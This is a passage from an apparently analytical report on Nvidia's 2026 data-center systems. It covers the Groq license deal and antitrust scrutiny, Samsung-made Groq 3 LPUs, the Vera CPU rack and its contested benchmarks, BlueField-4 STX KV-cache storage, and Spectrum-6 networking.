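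Outlook Business' *What Nvidia-Groq $20Bn Deal Means* describes Nvidia as taking all of Groq's assets except the cloud business, but Groq's statement mentions no such transfer. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia to license technology from inference chip startup Groq* (2025) attributes the $20 billion figure to Alex Davis, who runs Disruptive, an investment firm that had put more than $500 million into Groq. Three months before the deal, investors had valued the whole company at about $6.9 billion, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia agrees to buy Groq assets for $20B*.

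Nvidia's annual report gives a lower price than the reported $20 billion. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) quotes $13 billion paid at closing and another $4 billion, including interest, due within a year. In its quarterly report, NVIDIA (2026) still owed $3.96 billion of this on April 26 under the "Groq, Inc. non-exclusive license agreement". Pay promised to the new employees might account for some of the $3 billion difference, because companies usually book such pay separately.

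Nvidia recorded $2.5 billion of the $17 billion as developed technology and $14.4 billion as goodwill. Goodwill is the part of the price left after subtracting everything the buyer can value separately, and it includes the value of an experienced team. US accounting rules allow a company to record goodwill only when it takes over a business, so Nvidia accounted for the deal as an acquisition, though legally it bought a license and hired people. The split also suggests that Nvidia paid mainly for future work by Groq's engineers rather than their existing designs.

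### Did the license avoid a merger review?

In *Nvidia*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) think regulators would probably have blocked a full acquisition because of Nvidia's market share. The licence also let Nvidia get the designs and most of the team at once, without waiting for approval, and the company had a rack to show less than three months later.

Before the GTC launch, Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) named the deal in a letter to the federal antitrust agencies, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department. They wanted the agencies to stop large technology companies from avoiding merger review by hiring a startup's leaders and licensing its technology. The FTC's chair had said in January that the agency would investigate such deals.

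On March 19, Warren and Blumenthal wrote to Huang. They said Nvidia had about 90 percent of the market for high-end data-center GPUs and described Groq as an emerging competitor in inference, where Nvidia was less dominant. The license is non-exclusive, so Groq could offer the same technology to others, but the senators argue that the technology loses value to other companies once the engineers who would improve it work for Nvidia. They also cite a federal rule that requires agencies to look at the substance of a transaction if its form serves to avoid the law. Nvidia's goodwill entry gives that argument some support, although accounting rules and antitrust law apply different tests.

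The senators asked why Nvidia had not bought Groq, what share of the staff it had hired and who would own the LPU designs, and set a deadline of April 3 for answers. Neither company appears to have published a reply, and Nvidia's statement that it did not acquire Groq does not answer those questions. No agency is known to have challenged the deal.

### How the chip came to Samsung

Huang thanked Samsung at GTC for manufacturing the LPU and said the company was "cranking as hard as they can". He said the chip was in production and would ship in the second half of the year, "probably about Q3". He did not name the process or the factory. Reuters' *Samsung Makes Nvidia's Inference Chips, Reveals Jensen Huang* (2026) identified the process as Samsung's 4-nanometer node, and SamMobile (2026) specified the SF4X variant. SamMobile also noted that Samsung had last made Nvidia's GPUs for the 2020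 RTX 3000 series, before Nvidia moved GPU production to Taiwan's TSMC.

Patel and colleagues trace the choice of Samsung to Groq, not Nvidia. GlobalFoundries made Groq's first chip on an old 14-nanometer process. For the second, Groq went to Samsung, which had trouble finding customers for its advanced processes and offered good terms. Samsung also invested in Groq in August 2024 and again in September 2025. The plan was to use Samsung's plant in Austin, Texas, so that Groq could advertise an American-made chip. It is less certain where Samsung makes the current chip.

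That second chip never reached the market, because its links to other chips failed to run at the planned 112 gigabits per second. Its existence explains why Huang called the LP30 the third generation, which had puzzled More Than Moore. The LP30 seems not to have this problem, and Patel and colleagues say that Nvidia had no part in its design. Groq's engineers had evidently finished most of the work before the licence, which helps explain Nvidia's quick launch.

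### A chip that needs no HBM

By early 2026, TSMC's 3-nanometer process and HBM were both scarce, and Nvidia could not build as many GPUs as it could sell. An LPU uses neither. According to Patel and colleagues, it is a single large die and also does not need CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging, which mounts a processor and its HBM stacks side by side on a layer of fine wiring. They conclude that LPUs bring Nvidia additional revenue without reducing GPU production.

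| | Rubin GPU | Groq 3 LPU | LP40, as SemiAnalysis expected in March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | TSMC | Samsung | TSMC |
| Process | 3 nm | 4 nm (SF4X) | 3 nm (N3P) |
| Main memory | HBM beside the processor | SRAM on the chip | SRAM, with DRAM stacked on the chip |
| Advanced packaging | Yes | No | Yes |

The argument holds for the chip but less well for the whole system. When LPUs do only the feed-forward part of a model, each installation also needs Rubin GPUs, which contain the scarce parts. The LPX relieves the shortage only if the operator needs fewer GPUs with it than without it for the same output, and at moderate speeds that may not be the case. A model small enough to fit entirely in SRAM avoids the problem.

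Samsung's spare capacity did not last either. *Samsung Foundry sees higher 4nm volumes as Nvidia ramps Groq 3* (Wang, 2026) reported in August that 4-nanometer capacity was tight and prices were rising. Nvidia might give up the supply advantage altogether by having TSMC make the LP40, a later LPU. In June, Samsung was still negotiating to make that chip, according to Tech Times' *Samsung Pursues Nvidia HBM4E Supply and LP40 Foundry Work After Seoul Bilateral* (2026). Patel and colleagues expect the LP35, a smaller update due before the LP40, to stay at Samsung.

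### Ten thousand wafers a month

Wang put production at about 10,000 wafers a month and expected more than 15,000 in 2027. DIGITIMES's *NVIDIA甫宣布Groq 3 LPX量產 三星4奈米LPU良率傳突破80%* (2026) cited reports that the yield, the share of chips that work, exceeded 80 percent. None of these figures comes from Samsung or Nvidia.

Together they allow a rough estimate of the number of racks. The chip is close to the largest size that a lithography machine can expose in one step. If it measures 800 square millimeters, a wafer holds about 65, of which 52 would work. Ten thousand wafers a month would then yield 520,000 LPUs, enough for about 2,000 racks. Those racks could hold 125 copies of the 2-trillion-weight model at one byte per weight, and would need about 190 megawatts, based on Hadidi's estimate of the power draw. Huang said at GTC that Nvidia's suppliers could build Vera Rubin systems for several gigawatts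 of data centers a month. Even if that were only two gigawatts, the LPX racks would add less than a tenth to the power needed.

The order matters more to Samsung than that share suggests. Its foundry business had lost billions of dollars a year, and after Huang's speech analysts told Reuters that it might recover as early as 2027. By June, *엔비디아 자율주행칩 품는 삼성 파운드리…TSMC 병목에 '흑자 전환' 전망도* (권, 2026) reported talk of a profit in the third quarter of 2026, crediting Nvidia's self-driving chips as well as Groq 3.

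### A limit of GPUs or a premium extra?

The LPX can be read as an admission that GPUs are not enough for inference. Huang came close to admitting this when he said that at 1,000 tokens per second "we just don't have enough bandwidth". Nvidia also committed $17 billion to the deal, about two and a half times investors' earlier valuation of the whole company, Groq, and put its own prefill chip on hold. It plans more LPUs for later GPU generations, so the LPX is unlikely to be a stopgap.

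The other reading is that Nvidia has added a fast option to a GPU system for the few customers who will pay for it. In August, Nvidia described the LPX as "extending Vera Rubin NVL72 with fast token generation". Huang advised customers who mostly need high throughput to buy only Vera Rubin, and those who do a lot of coding or other high-value work to add Groq chips. When CRN asked whether server makers would offer the LPX, Buck indicated that Nvidia was concentrating on working directly with developers of trillion-parameter models.

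According to More Than Moore, the small SRAM on Groq's LPUs made large installations too inefficient per watt to be worthwhile unless a specific customer wanted one. Patel and colleagues still consider LPUs on their own uneconomical for serving tokens at scale, though customers may pay a large premium for the speed.

So far, the second reading fits the evidence better. GPUs run short of bandwidth at very high token rates, but Nvidia's design still relies on them for attention in the largest models, and the estimated output of LPX racks is small compared with that of Vera Rubin. That could change if agents make 1,000 tokens per second an ordinary requirement.

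## The Vera CPU rack

Groq chips help an agent's model generate text faster. Nvidia's CPU rack runs the ordinary programs the agent uses, such as compilers, web browsers and databases, as well as the code the agent writes. The rack holds 256 Vera CPUs, the same chip used alongside the GPUs in the Vera Rubin NVL72.

### When GPUs wait for CPUs

Reinforcement learning can occupy thousands of CPU cores at once. To train a model to write code this way, a developer gives it a set of tasks and has it attempt each one many times. Each attempt runs in its own environment, an isolated system with the files and tools for the task. The model edits files and runs programs there, and a test suite scores the result. The GPUs then adjust the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

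If one training step covers 1,024 tasks with 16 attempts each, it has 16,384 attempts. We assume that the GPUs of an NVL72 take five minutes to generate all the text, and that each attempt also needs two minutes on a CPU core to run its programs. The attempts then need 32,768 core-minutes in total. The 36 Vera CPUs in the same rack have 3,168 cores, so the programs take at least 10.3 minutes, and the GPUs are idle for more than half of that time. A Vera CPU rack has enough cores to run all the attempts at once. Most of the CPU work then overlaps with text generation, because the GPUs can continue some attempts while others run their programs.

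Even with plenty of cores, the GPUs in the simplest scheme can't adjust the weights until the last attempt has its score. If one test suite runs for a minute after the model has finished writing, the whole system waits for that minute. More cores don't help unless the tests can run in parallel, but a core that is 50 percent faster cuts the wait to 40 seconds. Developers can also use this time to start the next attempts early, much as Google overlapped writing and learning in the MLPerf test.

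In everyday use of agents, the GPUs can serve other users while one agent compiles a program, although that agent's KV cache still takes up memory. The delay mainly affects the user. In the trace by Zhu and colleagues, the average request took 4.3 minutes, and the model spent just under two of them writing. Even if CPU work filled the other 2.4 minutes, which is surely too high, a core 50 percent faster would shorten the request by only 18 percent. The CPU matters more as the model writes faster. If the model wrote ten times as fast, the same core would cut the now shorter request by 31 percent.

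Nvidia bases its case for fast cores on data from 163,594 agent sessions, which typically consist of a long chain of steps, each dependent on the one before, with short bursts of parallel work. In one 33-minute Claude Code session, the main agent spent most of the time on such a chain. This is good reason to think faster cores would shorten a single session. But an operator running thousands of sessions also cares how many fit on a server, and several environments can share a core because each leaves it idle while the model generates text.

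### The chip and the rack

Vera has 88 Olympus cores, which Nvidia designed itself. Its predecessor, Grace, used cores designed by Arm. Olympus still runs Arm's instruction set, not the x86 instruction set used by Intel's and AMD's server chips.

An Olympus core can decode ten instructions per clock cycle. Cozma and Lam (2026), in *NVIDIA's Vera Whitepaper Has a Thread Loose*, single out the core's value prediction as unusual. When an instruction needs a number that has not yet arrived from memory, the core can guess the number and continue, then repeat the work if the guess was wrong. This helps with long chains of steps that depend on earlier results. Cozma and Lam are less impressed by the "spatial multithreading" that lets each core run two tasks at once. Nvidia contrasts it with x86 chips, which it says switch between tasks, but those chips also execute instructions from both tasks in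 the same cycle.

The memory is LPDDR5X, a low-power type common in laptops. Eight modules hold up to 1.5 terabytes and deliver up to 1.2 terabytes per second. The twelve DDR5 modules of a current AMD server chip deliver at most about 0.6 terabytes per second, and they serve more cores. Nvidia says Vera's memory draws under 30 watts, compared with more than 100 for DDR5, though its white paper gives about 50. Vera's link to the GPUs in an NVL72 is seven times as fast as PCIe Gen 6, the standard connection.

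Most of the figures for the liquid-cooled rack follow from those for one chip:

| | One Vera CPU | Rack of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Cores | 88 | 22,528 |
| Threads | 176 | 45,056 |
| Memory | 1.5 TB | 384 TB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.2 TB/s | 307 TB/s |
| Maximum rated power, CPUs only | 450 W | 115 kW |

Nvidia (2026) advertises "more than 22,500 concurrent CPU environments", which is one per core. Each environment would have about 17 gigabytes of memory. CRN reports that the rack also contains 64 BlueField-4 processors, one for every four CPUs.

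### Fifty percent per core, three percent per chip

In March, Nvidia claimed that Vera was twice as efficient as "traditional CPUs" and 50 percent faster. The launch release doesn't name the processors or the tests. Buck told journalists that the comparison was with "today's modern x86 CPUs" and that the 50 percent referred to single-threaded performance, the speed at which one core runs one task. On May 31, Nvidia (2026) raised the claim to 1.8 times the speed of x86 processors.

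Nvidia published fuller results on July 21, in a white paper with scores from SPEC CPU 2026, an industry-standard suite. Nvidia ran the tests itself on a pre-production server with two Veras, and chose two of AMD's EPYC 9755 chips for comparison. According to Quartz (2026), Nvidia used the same compiler for both. ServeTheHome's *Diving Deeper on NVIDIA's Vera CPU* lists the scores alongside published results for other AMD servers. The table also includes the score that Nvidia later cited for Venice, AMD's next generation, on the assumption that it is for two 256-core chips.

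| Two-processor server | Cores | Integer throughput score | Score per core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | 176 | 925 | 5.3 |
| EPYC 9755, Nvidia's comparison | 256 | 898 | 3.5 |
| EPYC 9755, AMD's compiler | 256 | over 1,000 | over 3.9 |
| EPYC "Turin Dense" | 384 | over 1,200 | over 3.1 |
| EPYC "Venice" | 512 | 2,070 | 4.0 |

Vera scores 50 percent higher per core than the AMD server Nvidia chose for comparison, as Nvidia claimed in March. The whole Vera server leads by 3 percent, because AMD's has 45 percent more cores. That lead disappears if AMD's server uses AMD's own compiler.

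ServeTheHome objects that the EPYC 9755 is neither AMD's fastest chip per core nor its best for total throughput. AMD's fastest cores run at up to 5 gigahertz, about 20 percent higher than the 9755's. Even allowing for that difference, Vera leads on every single-threaded integer test in Nvidia's results.

These results don't support the claim of doubled efficiency. Two Vera chips have nearly the same throughput as two EPYCs. Vera is rated at 450 watts plus about 50 for memory, and the EPYC at 500 plus about 100, so Vera would be roughly a quarter more efficient. Ratings are only a rough guide to actual power draw, but this estimate is far below double.

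Some of Nvidia's other evidence came from partners such as Redpanda, a data-streaming company that reported up to 5.5 times lower latency on Vera than on other systems. ServeTheHome called that test "NVIDIA-blessed" and far from comprehensive. Cozma and Lam also criticize the white paper for basing its claim of a 1.8-fold gain in reinforcement learning on an unlabeled pictogram.

### What outside testers measured

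The Linux hardware site Phoronix ran the first public tests in May at Nvidia's headquarters (Larabel, 2026, *NVIDIA Vera CPU Benchmarks*). On average, Vera was 10 percent faster than AMD's 5-gigahertz EPYC 9575F, 55 percent faster than Intel's Xeon 6980P and 63 percent faster than Grace. But Nvidia limited the choice of tests, allowed one day for them and did not permit power monitoring. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia offers restricted access to Vera CPU* notes that Vera didn't win most of the tests and that a few very strong results raised its average. Five days later, Nvidia cited Phoronix in its release as showing the "fastest overall performance across agentic workloads", without mentioning the restrictions.

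In October, Phoronix tested scientific programs and this time measured power, as ServerNews' *NVIDIA Vera показал превосходство над чипами AMD и Intel в HPC-бенчмарках* (2026) reports. Two Veras were the fastest pair overall, although their clocks ran at only 3.2 to 3.3 gigahertz, compared with up to 5 for the EPYC 9575F. They drew 842 watts on average, about the same as two EPYC 9755s and less than two Xeons, which approached a kilowatt. At equal power, Vera would have to be twice as fast as the 9755 to be twice as efficient. The Veras' power peaked at 1,044 watts, well above the two chips' combined rating of 900, so the reading may include the memory, which could make the comparison somewhat unfair to Vera.

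The German site TweakPC (2026), reporting on the same tests, says that Vera led in performance per watt in several measurements, while AMD stayed ahead in some programs. Vera did best where memory bandwidth was the bottleneck.

None of this measures a complete agent at work. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Nvidia's Vera CPU for the data center* found in late October that Vera had unmatched memory bandwidth and the best results in Python, the language behind much agent software. It also points out that no standard benchmark yet shows how much a CPU speeds up an agent's task from start to finish.

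### AMD answers with more cores

AMD replied in June with a comparison of 100-kilowatt racks. Its *Performance Projections Methodology* (2026) projects that a rack of 192-core Turin chips does 2.37 times as much work as a rack of Veras, and that a rack of 256-core Venice chips does 3.3 times as much. AMD had not tested Vera, so it multiplied Grace's results on six workloads, such as web serving and databases, by 1.63. That was Vera's average lead over Grace in Phoronix's tests, which used a different set of programs.

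The later SPEC scores allow a check of AMD's projections for one of the six workloads, integer throughput. AMD projected leads of 1.6 times for Turin and 2.4 times for Venice, assuming that a rack holds 15 percent fewer Turin servers than Vera servers, and 29 percent fewer Venice servers. With the same assumptions and the 2026 scores, the leads are about 1.1 and 1.6 times. AMD used the 2017 version of the suite, so the two calculations aren't exactly comparable, but both put AMD ahead.

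An AMD executive was pleased with the Vera scores Nvidia published in July, saying, "I actually thought we were beating them by smaller numbers" (Roach, 2026, *AMD exec was 'very happy' to see Nvidia's Vera performance results*).

Nvidia responded that Vera is up to 1.5 times as fast per core as Venice on four tests relevant to agents. It had no Venice results for those tests, so it estimated them from the total score of 2,070 and from how Turin performs on each. Based on the total scores, Vera is 1.3 times as fast per core. But AMD also offers Venice with fewer, faster cores. According to AMD's own figures in Tom's Hardware's *AMD shares first official benchmarks for EPYC 'Venice' CPUs, targets Nvidia*, the 96-core version is 20 percent faster per core than Vera. If those figures hold up, it would also beat Vera in total throughput.

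Intel's upcoming Clearwater Forest also relies on a high core count, with up to 288 cores per chip. Intel still had about two-thirds of the server CPU market in July, and AMD had most of the rest.

### Buyers without GPUs

Nvidia has named many prospective customers for Vera on its own, but it describes most of them as "planning" or "exploring" its use. Its March list included Alibaba, ByteDance, Meta and Oracle. In the summary of its May release, Nvidia said Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI were "planning to adopt" the chip, but later in the release it said Anthropic was "evaluating" it and OpenAI and SpaceXAI were "exploring" it. Nvidia said it delivered Vera chips to all three in June. These may have been small numbers for testing, since Nvidia promised general availability only for the fall.

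Roach (2026) reports in *Nvidia and Oracle bring Vera CPU instances online in multi-gigawatt deployment* that Oracle's cloud made standalone Vera CPUs generally available on October 28. Oracle also plans clusters that connect Rubin GPUs to Intel's Xeon 6, so even a large Vera customer does not need Nvidia's CPU for all its Nvidia GPUs. For companies that don't need a whole rack, Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro offer Vera in ordinary air-cooled servers with two processors.

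### A rack for climate models

On November 16, Nvidia announced a second CPU rack, for scientific computing. It has 192 Vera CPUs in trays of eight, for a total of 16,896 cores, with about 300 terabytes of memory and a petabyte of storage. It uses the NVL72's chassis, power supply and cooling.

The rack is for simulations that don't use GPUs, such as many in weather, climate and molecular research. A climate model divides the atmosphere into cells and updates all of them at every time step. It does fairly little arithmetic on each number it reads, so memory bandwidth often limits its speed, as it does in decode. The rack offers more than 200 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Each CPU handles a region of the atmosphere and has to exchange values with other CPUs at the region's borders. Nvidia connects the CPUs with InfiniBand, a network common in supercomputers. Its switches can combine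 results in transit, so the CPUs spend less time coordinating.

DKRZ, Germany's climate computing center, has chosen Vera for its next supercomputer, HLRE-5. The Texas Advanced Computing Center had already planned Vera nodes for its Horizon system, and in March it reported "impressive early results" from six scientific applications. The October measurements include the weather model WRF and the fluid-dynamics program OpenFOAM, so they are more relevant to these buyers than Nvidia's agent benchmarks.

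## The BlueField-4 STX storage rack and the Spectrum-6 SPX network rack

The BlueField-4 STX rack holds flash storage that all the GPUs in a POD share. While an agent waits for a program to finish on a CPU, or for its user to come back, it generates no tokens, but its KV cache still takes up GPU memory. The server can free that memory by moving the cache to the STX rack. The Spectrum-6 SPX rack holds the switches that carry traffic between racks.

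### Keep, move or recompute

The earlier formula for the size of a KV cache assumed two bytes per number. With *b* bytes per number, it becomes

$$\text{KV cache in bytes} = 2 \times L \times h \times d \times b \times n$$

A model with 60 layers (*L*), 8 key-value heads (*h*), keys and values of 128 numbers each (*d*) and one byte per number (*b*) stores about 123 kilobytes for each of the *n* tokens. If a token is four letters long, that is about 30,000 times the size of the text. A session of 100,000 tokens needs 12 gigabytes and a session of a million needs 123, so a Rubin GPU with 288 gigabytes of HBM can hold at most two of the longer sessions.

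When a session pauses, the server can keep the cache in GPU memory, which lets the session resume at once but leaves less room for other users. It can move the cache to cheaper memory and fetch it later. Or it can delete the cache and run the whole text through prefill again. The arithmetic for that last option is roughly

$$\text{operations} = 2 \cdot N \cdot n + 2 \cdot L \cdot H \cdot d \cdot n^2$$

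where *N* is the number of weights and *H* the number of attention heads, which is larger than *h* when several heads share their keys and values. The second term is the work of attention. It grows with the square of the length because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones.

Suppose the model has 31 billion weights and 64 attention heads. The table compares recomputing the cache on one Rubin GPU, at its peak 8-bit speed, with fetching it at 800 gigabits per second, the link speed of the BlueField-4 in each NVL72 compute tray.

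| Length of session | Size of cache | Time to fetch | Time to recompute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 1.2 GB | 0.01 s | 0.04 s |
| 100,000 tokens | 12 GB | 0.12 s | 0.9 s |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 123 GB | 1.2 s | 60 s |

Fetching is about three times as fast as recomputing for the short session and almost 50 times as fast for the longest. But four GPUs share each link, so if all four fetch at once, each transfer takes four times as long, and recomputing becomes slightly faster for the short session. Even then, fetching lets the GPU serve other users while the data is on its way.

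Compressing the cache makes fetching it even more attractive. DeepSeek-V3's cache takes up about 35 kilobytes per token, so 100,000 tokens' worth would cross the same link in 0.035 seconds. The operator of such a model also needs less storage.

### A flash layer between memory and ordinary storage

In a technical article from January, Nvidia sorts the places where a server can keep a cache into levels, and adds a new one, G3.5:

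| Level | Location | Access time | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | HBM on the GPU | Nanoseconds | Caches in use |
| G2 | Memory of the CPU | 10 to 100 nanoseconds | Overflow from the GPU |
| G3 | Flash drives in the server or rack | Microseconds | Caches used recently |
| G3.5 | Flash drives shared over Ethernet | Not stated | Caches that any GPU in the POD may need |
| G4 | Ordinary shared storage | Milliseconds | Files and results that have to last |

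STX is Nvidia's design for the storage hardware, and CMX is the KV cache system that runs on it. Nvidia introduced CMX in January as ICMS and had changed some of the design by March. Lockwood, a storage engineer at VAST Data, an Nvidia partner, calls the differences between the two versions very confusing.

In his January speech at CES, which Lockwood quotes, Huang said each enclosure has four BlueField-4 processors, each with 150 terabytes of flash. He said every GPU gets 16 terabytes, which is enough for 1,300 of the 100,000-token sessions in the example above. The GPU's own HBM could hold 23 of them if it held nothing else, and its share of the CPU memory in an NVL72 could hold about 60.

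Ordinary shared storage could hold as much, but it does work that a KV cache doesn't need. It keeps several copies of each file and checks in the background that they agree, because a company must not lose its records, whereas a lost cache can be recomputed. NAND Research's *NVIDIA STX & CMX*, an analyst's report on the launch, puts the storage delay at milliseconds, which is too slow for a cache in active use. In a separate report on Vera Rubin, NAND Research says the data usually passes from the drive through a storage controller, a file server and the CPU's memory before it reaches the GPU, and is copied at each stage.

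STX shortens this path by putting a BlueField-4 at each end, but the two are different chips. According to Nvidia, the BlueField-4 in a compute tray has a 64-core Grace CPU and an 800-gigabit-per-second network connection. The storage version combines the newer Vera CPU with a ConnectX-9 network card and reaches up to 1.6 terabits per second. Both have circuits that encrypt data and check it for errors as it passes, so the server's main CPU doesn't have to.

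The DOCA Memos software turns the flash drives into a cache. Nvidia describes it on its product page as a development kit with simple key-value functions, which let a program store data under a key and retrieve it with the same key. These keys are labels, unrelated to the keys in attention. The server divides each KV cache into blocks that cover a certain number of tokens. It can reuse a block only if all the text before it is identical, since every key and value after the first layer depends on the earlier tokens. Agents that start from the same long instructions can therefore share the blocks for those instructions.

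When an agent's session resumes, a block takes this path:

1. During the pause, Dynamo, Nvidia's serving software, has moved the block from the GPU to CPU memory and later to the STX rack.
2. The agent's tool returns a result, and a new request arrives. Dynamo looks up which blocks of the session still exist and sends the request to a GPU that already has some of them nearby.
3. For a block in the STX rack, Nvidia's transfer library NIXL starts a fetch. The BlueField-4 in the compute tray sends the request over Ethernet.
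4. The BlueField-4 in the storage rack finds the block, reads it from flash and sends it back. The network writes it directly into the memory of the receiving machine, a method known as RDMA, without involving the CPU.
5. The block arrives in CPU or GPU memory, ideally before the GPU needs it. Nvidia calls this prestaging.
6. The GPU runs prefill on the new tokens only and starts decoding.

In the last step, the median call in the trace by Zhu and colleagues would have only 875 tokens to process instead of 120,000.

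### Five times the throughput of what?

In the March release on STX, Nvidia (2026) promised up to five times as many tokens per second "compared with traditional storage". In the platform release, Nvidia credited the same gain to DOCA Memos and named "general-purpose storage architectures" as the baseline. Nvidia narrowed the claim to "long-context workloads" in a June overview. Nvidia did not specify the model, text length, number of users or storage product used for comparison in any of these documents.

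Nvidia says GPUs spend less time idle or recomputing old text. If that explains the whole fivefold increase, GPUs with traditional storage waste 80 percent of their time. The trace by Zhu and colleagues allows a rough check of when this could happen. Its median history is 119,000 tokens, and its average output is about 520 tokens. With the model from the example above, the history's cache is 14.6 gigabytes, which a Rubin GPU reads in 0.76 milliseconds. The GPU must read it for every output token, so decode takes about 0.4 seconds of GPU time per call, excluding the time to read the weights, which the user shares with others. Recomputing the history takes 1.2 seconds.

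| How often the server recomputes the history | GPU time per call | Possible gain from better storage |
|---|---|---|
| At every call | 1.6 s | 4x |
| At about 3 percent of calls, which roughly matches the trace | 0.45 s | 1.1x |
| Never | 0.41 s | None |

Five times the throughput of a service that stores no caches is therefore realistic, and the same calculation gives a factor of 19 for a million tokens. A service like the ones in the trace already gets nearly all its input tokens from a cache, so perfect storage would raise its throughput by about a tenth. Nvidia's baseline, traditional storage, lies somewhere between the two. For a fivefold increase over that baseline, traditional storage would have to be so slow that servers recompute most histories anyway, or that GPUs often have no other user to serve while they wait.

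The flash layer can't supply the history for every call either. In Huang's January description, an enclosure serves about 37 GPUs through four 800-gigabit processors, which gives each GPU 11 gigabytes per second. The 1.6-terabit version would double that. But a GPU that finishes a call every 0.41 seconds would need 36 gigabytes per second to load each history from flash. Busy sessions therefore have to stay in GPU or CPU memory, and STX helps with sessions that have paused for longer.

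The gain should be small for short chats, for documents that a model reads only once, and when CPU memory can hold all the paused sessions. Prestaging also works better when the server can predict how long a pause will last, which may be possible while a compiler runs but not while a user is away.

Capacity also matters. WEKA, a storage company with a competing way to extend GPU memory, published a chart in which, when there is too little room for caches, faster memory raises throughput only up to a point. An operator whose servers keep deleting caches for lack of space could gain a lot from 16 terabytes per GPU, even at moderate speed.

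In its March STX release, Nvidia claimed four times the power efficiency of CPU-based storage, and in June it claimed "up to 5x better power efficiency for KV cache operations". Both figures apply to the storage equipment, which draws far less power than the GPUs. If storage used 5 percent of a data center's power, a fivefold improvement would free 4 percent of the total. NAND Research expects the effect on GPUs to depend on the workload and advised buyers to wait for production data from early adopters.

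### Who builds STX products

Nvidia supplies the processors, the network and the reference design, and other companies build the finished storage systems. On May 31, Nvidia (2026) listed twelve storage companies that were building on STX: Cloudian, DDN, Dell, Everpure (formerly Pure Storage), Hitachi Vantara, HPE, IBM, MinIO, NetApp, Nutanix, VAST Data and WEKA. Eight manufacturers, up from three in March, were developing the hardware: AIC, ASUS, Foxconn, Gigabyte, Quanta, Supermicro, Wistron and Wiwynn.

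The length of this list is a poor guide to how far along the products were. Lockwood went through the partners' statements on the January version and found that most were vague. Dell was "developing storage solutions", and IBM promised efficient sharing of caches without explaining how. Only VAST described a working arrangement, in which its software runs on the BlueField-4 in each GPU server and data goes from a remote drive straight into GPU memory. The comparison strongly favors VAST, which is Lockwood's employer, but VAST's description is specific enough to check. It also differs from Nvidia's account, since VAST gives programs access to the cache through a file system rather than through DOCA.

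The design suits some partners poorly. WEKA's existing product uses the flash drives inside the GPU servers and the fast network between GPUs. Lockwood argues that it would lose most of that advantage if storage moved to separate enclosures on the slower storage network. NAND Research sees a broader risk that, if Nvidia defines the blueprint, storage companies will have less to set them apart and will depend on Nvidia's plans.

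Large AI developers may not need these companies' software. A KV cache never changes once written and needs no backup, so the software to manage it can be fairly simple, and Lockwood expects the largest model developers to write their own.

Nvidia named eight companies that planned to adopt STX for KV caches: CoreWeave, Crusoe, IREN, Lambda, Mistral AI, Nebius, Oracle and Vultr. Supermicro showed a server at GTC in March, before partners' software had been ported and validated. In May, Nvidia still expected the first products in the second half of the year. That month it also added security software to STX, including a tool that checks whether an agent may open a particular file.

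### Traffic between racks

A GPU in an NVL72 can send almost seven times as much data per second to the other 71 GPUs in its rack as to GPUs in other racks. Nvidia calls traffic among the machines in a data center "east-west", and traffic between those machines and users or storage "north-south". In the NVL72, ConnectX-9 cards handle east-west traffic and BlueField-4 processors handle north-south traffic. According to Lockwood, caches from an STX rack travel over the north-south network, so they don't compete with traffic between GPUs.

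Training is the most demanding workload for the east-west network. After each step, GPUs in many racks have to combine their adjustments to the weights, and none can continue until the slowest transfer has arrived. If a step involves 10,000 transfers and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting stuck in a queue, 63 percent of steps will have at least one delay. Standard Ethernet allows such queues because most office and web traffic can tolerate them. Spectrum-X, Nvidia's version, spreads each stream of data over the available paths, routes around broken links and slows senders before a queue overflows.

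The Spectrum-6 switch chip has a capacity of 102.4 terabits per second, twice that of the previous generation, divided into 512 lanes of 200 gigabits per second each. An operator can combine four lanes into one port, which gives 128 ports of 800 gigabits per second, or use the lanes separately. Separate lanes allow what Nvidia calls a multiplane network, in which the four lanes of a connection lead to four different switches. If one switch fails, the machine stays connected with three quarters of its bandwidth.

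This arrangement also makes the network flatter. In a network with two layers of switches, each switch in the lower layer uses half of its ports for machines and the other half for the upper layer. With *k* ports per switch, it can connect up to *k*²/2 machines at full speed:

| | One network of 800 Gb/s ports | Four planes of 200 Gb/s ports |
|---|---|---|
| Ports per switch | 128 | 512 |
| Most connections with two layers | 8,192 | 131,072 |
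| Layers needed for 131,072 connections | 3 | 2 |
| Switches needed for 131,072 connections | 5,120 | 3,072 |

In an article on the arrival of Spectrum-6 in the summer, Nvidia put the saving from multiplane networks at a factor of 1.7. The ratio of 1.67 in the last row supports this claim. Data also passes through fewer switches, which shortens the delay.

The article also includes Nvidia's claims that Spectrum-X has 1.6 times the network performance of "off-the-shelf Ethernet" and sustains 95 percent efficiency with more than 100,000 GPUs. These figures are harder to judge because Nvidia doesn't name the other switches or the test. StorageReview noted that Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 chip has the same switching capacity as Spectrum-6, 102.4 terabits per second, so Nvidia's case depends on how well its switches, network cards and software work together.

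The STX and Vera CPU racks use the same chip. According to Nvidia's article on the POD, switch trays in the middle of these racks connect to every machine in the rack through copper cables at the back, and have 32 sockets at the front for optical links to the rest of the POD.

Customers can order the SPX rack with Nvidia's Quantum-X800 InfiniBand switches instead of Ethernet switches. Operators who already run InfiniBand may prefer to keep it for training, but Ethernet is more familiar to most data center operators and available from many suppliers. Customers who choose InfiniBand still need Ethernet, because Nvidia's STX design uses it to connect the storage.

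### Moving the optics next to the chip

At these speeds, copper cables work only over a few meters, so links between racks use glass fiber. In most data centers, a pluggable transceiver, a module about the size of a finger that plugs into the front of the switch, turns the switch chip's electrical signals into light. The electrical signal weakens and distorts as it crosses the circuit board to the module, so the module needs a signal processor to restore it. Both this processor and the module's lasers draw power.

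With co-packaged optics, the component that converts between electrical and optical signals sits in the same package as the switch chip. The electrical signal travels only a very short distance, so it needs less power to send and less correction on arrival. The lasers move to a separate module, where each one supplies several links. In his slides for the Hot Chips conference, Shainer (2025) of Nvidia says this cuts the number of lasers by three-quarters.

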